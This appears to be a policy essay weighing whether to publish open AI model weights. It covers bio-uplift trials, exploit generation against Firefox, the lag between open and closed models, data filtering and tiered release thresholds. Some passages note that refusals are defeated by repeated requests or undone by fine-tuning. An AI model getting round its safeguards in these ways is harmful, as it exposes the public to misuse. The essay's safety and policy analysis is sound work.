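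Those tests covered planning, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The median forecaster had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

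Open-weight advocates can fairly cite this as evidence that models of that generation did not turn amateurs into virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks.

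Uplift looks much larger for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The groups were small, with ten people on the written problems and 47 on the programming ones. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. By those rounded figures, the ratio is nearer 3.4, and novices with models still got most answers wrong.

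People often attribute the gap between the two results to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from laboratory work. Models had already done very well on written tests of this skill. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models may not help novices much.

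*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) casts doubt on that explanation by re-examining the trial's notebooks and chat logs. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with models who asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

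Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

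These estimates differ enough to reverse a policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.1% without a model, and that publishing the model lowers the yearly chance of entrenchment by 0.1 percentage points. If publication makes an attack 1.4 times as likely, it adds 0.04 points of risk, and the benefit equals the harm if entrenchment is 0.4 times as bad as an attack. If publication makes an attack 4.16 times as likely, it adds about 0.32 points, and the break-even ratio rises to 3.2. Someone who thinks entrenchment is twice as bad as an attack would publish in the first case and withhold in the second. Success on a test is a poor measure of success in an attack, so neither multiplier is a literal estimate of the added risk, but people who rely on different trials can easily reach estimates that differ this much.

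They can also misjudge each other. An advocate who cites the laboratory trial and calls bioterrorism fears overblown may sound indifferent to a pandemic, when they simply doubt that a model would help cause one.

None of these trials measures what publishing weights would add, because they compare using a model with using the internet. Measuring that would require comparing a world with the published weights to one without them. In the computer-based study, participants mainly used closed models, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Another open release adds less if attackers can already get help that easily from closed models or existing open ones.

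Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help settle some arguments. Buytaert would let a government block a release on clear evidence of mass-casualty danger, so a trial that produced such evidence could change his mind. The results would hardly change Greenblatt's view, because it depends mainly on the risk of AI takeover.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Cybersecurity offers direct evidence on both sides. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies a fix can work out which flaw it repairs. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers showed in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

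This favours attackers until users get the update. Firefox's developers could shorten the wait and use the same model to look for flaws before anyone else does. The balance between attackers and defenders depends heavily on how quickly an organisation can install a repair, which is much harder for a hospital with old equipment than for a browser company.

Hugging Face's defence against the escaped OpenAI models in July is the best-known case on the other side. It used the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. Both may be right, since Hugging Face is unusually well equipped to run an open model in an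 emergency.

Biological attacks have left much less evidence to study. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, whereas investigators can study a huge number of cyberattacks. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge prevents more attacks. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Few people with the skill to carry out such an attack seem to want to, and a model would not obviously change that.

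Defences against biological attacks are weak. In February 2026 no American law required companies that make DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences, though two senators had just introduced a bill that would. The Trump administration had also laid off nearly a quarter of the federal health department's staff. A software company can send its users a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. So biology probably favours attackers more than computing does, as Amodei assumes. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how defences work and has little measurement to support it.

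Much of the quarrel over defence may come from people having different attacks in mind. The July letter's signatories draw their examples from cybersecurity, while Amodei stresses viruses, so each could accept the other's facts without changing position. To an observer, the signatories seem to care more about monopoly and Amodei more about victims, but Amodei names authoritarian power as his primary concern. Better evidence could lead both to agree that developers should publish models that are good at hacking once defenders have had time to use them, and withhold models that would help make a pandemic virus. People who think permanent dictatorship is far worse than any pandemic would still object to withholding those models.

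### Is the lag long enough to prepare?

Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first, and defenders can use the months before open models catch up. Estimates of this gap depend on what researchers measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The 4 to 7 months that bear on Alexander's argument come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

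Epoch AI, a research group, has also measured the lag, both for hacking and for general ability:

| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

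The two groups use different tests, so the rows do not form a single trend. Still, the estimates fairly consistently put the lag at well under a year, with no sign that it is steadily shrinking toward zero. None of them covers biology separately, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. Two closed models released in April 2026, one of them Claude Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the strongest closed models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox three months later suggest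 that open models were catching up, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

A six-month lag gives defenders plenty of time to repair a particular flaw but far too little to replace a hospital's equipment. They also benefit from the lag only if they can use the stronger closed model. If a laboratory keeps a model for its own staff and doesn't give defenders access through something like Project Glasswing, a rival may publish a similar model before any hospital or bank can prepare. Attackers pay less with an open model. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

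The same lag also measures how far the leading companies are ahead of everyone else. People who fear concentrated power would like it to be short, and people who fear attacks would like it to be long. A remark such as "open models are catching up too fast" may therefore reflect only a belief about how long defenders need to prepare, even though it sounds like a ranking of the harms. Ngo wanted open models to stay a year or two behind, but someone with the same values who believed that defenders could prepare in three months would be content with the present lag.

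More precise measurements of the lag would therefore resolve less of the disagreement than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan already accept that open models are only months behind, and argue that restrictions would gain too little time to justify their drawbacks. The main evidence both sides lack is about preparation, such as how long hospitals and power companies take to fix a serious flaw after someone reports it to them.

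### Who can run Kimi K3?

Publishing a model spreads power only to people who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible, and estimates that running DeepSeek's V3 on one's own machines took at least $256,000 worth of chips at early 2025 prices.

Kimi K3 is larger. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% more memory than the weights need. That comes to roughly 1.9 terabytes, or 14 of the Nvidia H200 chips they describe, which hold 141 gigabytes and cost about $32,000 each. The chips would therefore cost about $450,000, before servers and electricity. Moonshot AI designed K3 to use only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, about 4%, for each piece of text. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* explains that this makes the model cheap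 to run once it is loaded but does not reduce the memory it needs, because every parameter has to be ready for use.

Hardly any household can spend $450,000 on chips, but a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal gang could, and others can rent the hardware by the hour. Most people will use K3 through a hosting company, which can log their requests or cut them off much as Anthropic can, but they can switch hosts, unlike customers of a closed model.

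Far fewer organisations can train a strong model than can run one. The developer Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks in one stage of training its open model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is hundreds of times as many chips as a copy of K3 needs to run, even though Beam has less than a fifth as many parameters as K3. Open weights therefore let many organisations use a strong model but leave a few companies, and the governments that control their chips, to decide whether to build the next one.

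Smaller models partly make up for this. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home graphics card matched the best models of a year or less earlier. This probably matters more for misuse than for the balance of power. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus stays dangerous when better models appear, at least until defences improve. But a year-old model is much less useful to a citizen who wants protection from a government with the newest AI.

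Hardware limits and the lag may therefore shrink Δc more than Δm in the break-even calculation. In the earlier invented examples, cutting Δc from 2 points to 0.2 raised the break-even ratio from 0.5 to 5. Two people who both think entrenchment is twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe could still disagree about release because one pictures K3 in every home and the other pictures it in a dozen data centres.

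The second person can sound resigned to oligarchy. Amodei invites this reading when he says that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. Supporters of open weights could answer him with evidence that customers escape pressure by changing hosts. The three weeks in June 2026 when Anthropic had to switch off two of its models were a natural test. If many customers moved to open models and kept working, that would support the supporters' claim about lock-in and dependence. It would be weaker evidence that open weights protect customers from a government that could order every host in the country to stop.

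### Safeguards that survive publication

The disagreement over misuse would also shrink if developers could publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse does not achieve this, because people with the weights can undo that training. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and helped with 81.5% of harmless ones, but those figures are for the unaltered model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally when AISI tested it, and testers could get past a refusal by repeating the request a few times, without altering the model. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something else.

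Developers could instead leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that they should exclude the microbiology of infectious diseases altogether. He accepts that this would make models less useful for some research but suspects the trade-off is worth it.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested a narrower version of this idea in an August 2025 paper, "Deep Ignorance". They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and did no worse on unrelated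 subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

This is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as those models and might infer missing facts from the biology it was trained on. Filtering is also harder for hacking, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to fix.

In modular training, a related idea, the developer steers what a model learns about a dangerous subject into one part of the network, then deletes that part before publication. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed one such method, gradient routing, in 2024 and tried it on small models. The advantage of modular training over filtering is that the developer could keep the complete model for vaccine researchers. Someone would have to decide which researchers qualified, so some central control would return, but only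 over that subject. Everyone else could still download the rest of the model and use it without permission.

Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the danger to a half or a third. In the example with a break-even ratio of 5, cutting Δm to a half would lower the ratio to 2.5, and cutting it to a third would lower it to about 1.7. Someone who thinks entrenchment is twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe would still oppose release at 2.5 but support it at 1.7. If this person came to support release after reading a new paper on data filtering, an outsider could wrongly conclude that they had changed their mind about how bad dictatorship is.

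If filtering worked at the scale of K3, Seger and colleagues would lose one of their main reasons for keeping a model like it closed, and advocates of openness would lose little by accepting a filtered version. The two groups would still disagree about hacking. Filtering would also do little about the hostile states that worry Ngo, because a government with its own virologists could supply the missing knowledge.

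## Testing and tiered release: how a threshold contains a ranking

Even if developers learn to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model as large as Kimi K3, someone will have to decide whether the result is safe enough to publish. Many people want developers to test their models, publish those that pass and restrict the rest. Amodei, who runs a closed laboratory, and Buytaert, who supports open weights, each propose a rule of this kind. Such schemes, often called tiered release, still require a judgment about which harm is worse, though they seem to avoid the choice between open and closed models. Someone has to choose the pass mark, and the right one depends partly on how bad it would be to keep the model closed.

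### From a test to a decision

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, have published one of the most detailed schemes. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions. For a yellow model, it might give access only to vetted researchers at first, or sell online access while it decides whether to publish the weights. It keeps a red model unpublished unless a later evaluation changes its zone.

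Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the weights came last. By October 2026, researchers had still used it for the attacks on Firefox.

Testers can examine a closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. With an open model, they have to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones.

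They would also consider how well society could withstand an attack. This is reasonable for a hosted service, which a company can offer in one country at a time. Published weights reach every country at once, so a developer would have to account for the least prepared countries as well as its own.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three options for who assigns a model to a tier. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast, but nobody checks them. Legislators can write limits into law, which gives them authority but makes them slow to change. The paper favours independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, applying criteria from an international standards organisation.

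Whoever decides needs a way to turn a test score into a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through a particular laboratory task. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm society will accept, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe. Testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator who sets a capability threshold assumes an acceptable level of risk, even if it is never written down.

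### Two regulators and one test result

In this invented example, two regulators, Ruth and Omar, use the same test, which gives each model a danger score from 0 to 100. They agree that publishing a model raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points for each point it scores, and that publishing a frontier model lowers the probability of entrenchment by 0.2 percentage points. But Ruth thinks entrenchment would be twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe, and Omar thinks four times as bad.

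The break-even calculation therefore gives them different limits:

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of entrenchment compared with misuse | 2 times | 4 times |
| Most misuse risk they will accept | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points |
| Highest score they will allow | 40 | 80 |
| Decision on a model that scores 60 | Withhold | Publish |

Ruth and Omar interpret the test the same way and agree about its consequences. More accurate testing would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the score below 40 or above 80.

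Someone who knew only the pass marks could not work out the rankings. Ruth's mark of 40 would also suit a regulator who shared Omar's values but thought publication lowered the probability of entrenchment by only 0.1 points. A regulator who gave no weight to lost openness would have a pass mark of zero, since nothing would offset even a tiny risk. In practice, regulators allow some risk for the sake of cheaper software or easier research, which means they count some losses from closure and leave out others.

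Real tests are also less precise. If the testers can say only that the score lies between 30 and 70, Omar will publish, because the whole range is below his threshold of 80. Ruth's threshold of 40 falls inside the range, so her decision depends on who has the burden of proof. She will withhold the model if the developer has to show that it scores below 40, and allow publication if she has to show that it scores above 40.

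### Who has to prove what

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the burden on developers. They would allow openness only where there is credible evidence that people can control the risks. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, and conclude that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all".

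The US government took nearly the opposite position in July 2024. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had studied open weights at President Biden's request. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them. NTIA had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and thought any future restriction should require "significant evidence" of risk.

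NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence could mean finding it only after a developer had released a dangerous model. It therefore wanted officials to watch the strongest closed models, whose abilities usually reach open ones later. It called this lag the "policymaking runway". Recent estimates put it at a few months, a short time for an agency to find a danger, consult lawyers and issue a rule.

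The agency proposed that the government consider acting once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits. The word "substantially" can matter as much as a severity ratio. If it means by a factor of two, Ruth can block a model only when it adds more than 0.8 points of misuse risk, so her pass mark rises from 40 to 80, the same as Omar's. She has only accepted a different standard of proof, but an outsider might think she has come to share his fear of dictatorship.

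Regulators also have to decide what counts as added risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each new model with those already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can lead to accepting more and more risk, because some unsafe models are already widely available. Twenty releases that each added 0.05 points would add one point in total, more than Ruth or Omar would accept from a single model. They might still approve all twenty if each release also made entrenchment less likely, but later releases would probably reduce that risk less as strong open models became common.

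### Does lost openness count?

Özcan and colleagues list wider access and faster research among the benefits of open weights. They also admit that strict safety rules might eventually leave most of the world without access to the strongest models, and suggest that this may be the safest course for society. They do not weigh how those who still have access might use their advantage. In the break-even calculation, this amounts to treating Δc as zero once a model fails. They may believe that other laws can restrain whoever holds the models, so the omission does not show that they consider dictatorship the lesser harm.

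NTIA counted concentration as a harm, warning that the largest AI companies could become entrenched and seriously damage competition. It wanted officials to consider the benefits of openness fully when they set thresholds. But when it discusses competition, it means monopoly and oligopoly, which are much milder than entrenched rule. It also doubted that open weights would do much to loosen control of the most advanced models, because few organisations have the chips and staff to develop them. Open weights might even make the market look more competitive than it is. A regulator could therefore follow NTIA's method, give concentration its full weight and still find that Δc is small.

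Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from preparing some of the technical documentation required of other developers. The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk". A model may fall into this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if it is open, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

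This line depends on the amount of computation used in training, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3 would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens. Its licence might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because it puts conditions on large businesses.

The Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach in the European market and its likely effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. This definition is broad enough to cover a government using a model to repress people. It is poorly suited to the harm of only a few organisations having such a model, because withholding the weights contributes to that harm. The exemption helps developers of smaller open models, but the Act justifies it mainly on grounds of research, innovation and economic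 growth, and it does little to offset any concentration of power above the systemic-risk threshold.

Some newer proposals also praise openness but do not weigh it directly in the release decision. Tse and colleagues name the diffusion of power as one of the four main benefits of open weights, and advise developers to weigh benefits against risks. Yet they set their threshold by comparing a model's danger with society's ability to absorb it. Diffusion affects the result only indirectly, for instance if open models reduce defenders' dependence on a few providers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is stricter. It rates a model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields people would use it in, and its purpose and safety record. The worst rating decides the tier, so no benefit of wider access can move a model to a more open one.

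### When the tester holds the power

A body that decides who may use the strongest models has considerable power of its own. It sees them before the public does, can delay a company's product and may choose which researchers get access. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes could work with national security agencies and use classified information in their tests. This would help them judge a biological threat without publishing instructions for it. Classified testing would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model had failed the tests because it was dangerous or because the government did not want its opponents to have it.

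The restricted tier can also expose users to surveillance. In *MAIAM*, anyone who uses a frontier model has to identify themselves, and their activity is recorded. These records would help investigators trace an attack, but they would also let a repressive government identify journalists who were using AI to investigate it.

Restricted access can nevertheless resolve the disagreement between Ruth and Omar if they trust whoever controls it. Suppose that giving vetted groups access to the model that scored 60 adds 0.1 points of misuse risk and lowers the probability of entrenchment by 0.1 points. If the government captures the body that does the vetting, the reduction in entrenchment risk falls to 0.02 points. The table shows the change in expected harm compared with withholding the model, where each point of misuse risk counts as 1 and a minus sign means less harm:

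| Option | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| Vetted access, independent body | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Vetted access, captured body | 0.1 − 0.04 = +0.06 | 0.1 − 0.08 = +0.02 |

Both regulators prefer vetted access under an independent body. If the government has captured that body, Ruth would withhold the model from everyone and Omar would publish the weights. The claim that tiered release avoids the choice between open and closed release therefore depends heavily on institutions, as does the coup researchers' plan for sharing access.

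An analysis can easily leave this problem out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares controlled access, early access for defenders, and open release with and without safeguards, and finds that each policy is best under some assumptions. The model takes the size of the loss from a catastrophe as an input, so it can't be used to determine which catastrophe is worse. Its baseline includes a loss for the irreversibility of open release but sets the one-time losses from controlled access, including those from political capture, at zero. Commey varies this figure in later runs, but a regulator who used only the baseline would be assuming that the gatekeeper is honest.

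Some safeguards are fairly simple. Several bodies could test each model, a court could hear appeals, and testers could publish their results except for dangerous details. NTIA also favoured making test results public where possible. But a government that already controlled its courts could ignore most of these rules.

### Measures that most rankings can support

Some precautions reduce misuse without concentrating control of models. The best example is screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call for more rigorous screening, and Tse and colleagues give mandatory checks as an example of a defence that would make society more resilient. Howard mainly fears concentrated power and Greenblatt mainly fears AI takeover, but both can support screening because it makes an attack less likely while sacrificing little of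 what they want to protect.

NTIA illustrated how such a measure could affect release with a sample decision table. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. If the model helps someone with a master's degree and the materials come from a lightly regulated supplier, officials would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If the supplier is already heavily regulated, they would take no action on the same model.

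Screening would have a similar effect on Ruth. If it halved the misuse risk per point on the test, her pass mark would rise from 40 to 80. She and Omar would then both publish the model that scored 60.

Money for defence also appeals to people with different fears. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks software flaws found with AI's help and passes them to people who protect government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws. Supporters of open weights and closed laboratories could both welcome such a service. People who fear their own government might still want outsiders to oversee the service, because a list of unrepaired flaws would also be useful for spying.

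Bans on release divide the camps because they may reduce attacks but concentrate power further. People also disagree about whether bans would reduce attacks at all. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. In the baseline, Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. Nobody has measured the real times, but if these were right, a ban would hold back ordinary defenders for longer than well-resourced attackers. It could still prevent attacks by criminals with few resources, who might find no substitute for years.

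Support for screening is weak evidence of how severe someone thinks the harms are, because screening is worthwhile to anyone who thinks an attack would be bad and the cost is low. Ruth and Omar would both vote for it. Their rankings would matter if they had to choose how to spend a limited budget. Suppose the same money could either lower the probability of a misuse catastrophe by 0.3 points through better screening, or lower the probability of entrenchment by 0.1 points by giving courts and journalists their own computing power. For Ruth, the computing power is worth as much as a 0.2-point cut in misuse risk, so she would pay for screening. For Omar, it is worth as much as a 0.4-point cut, so he would fund the computing power.
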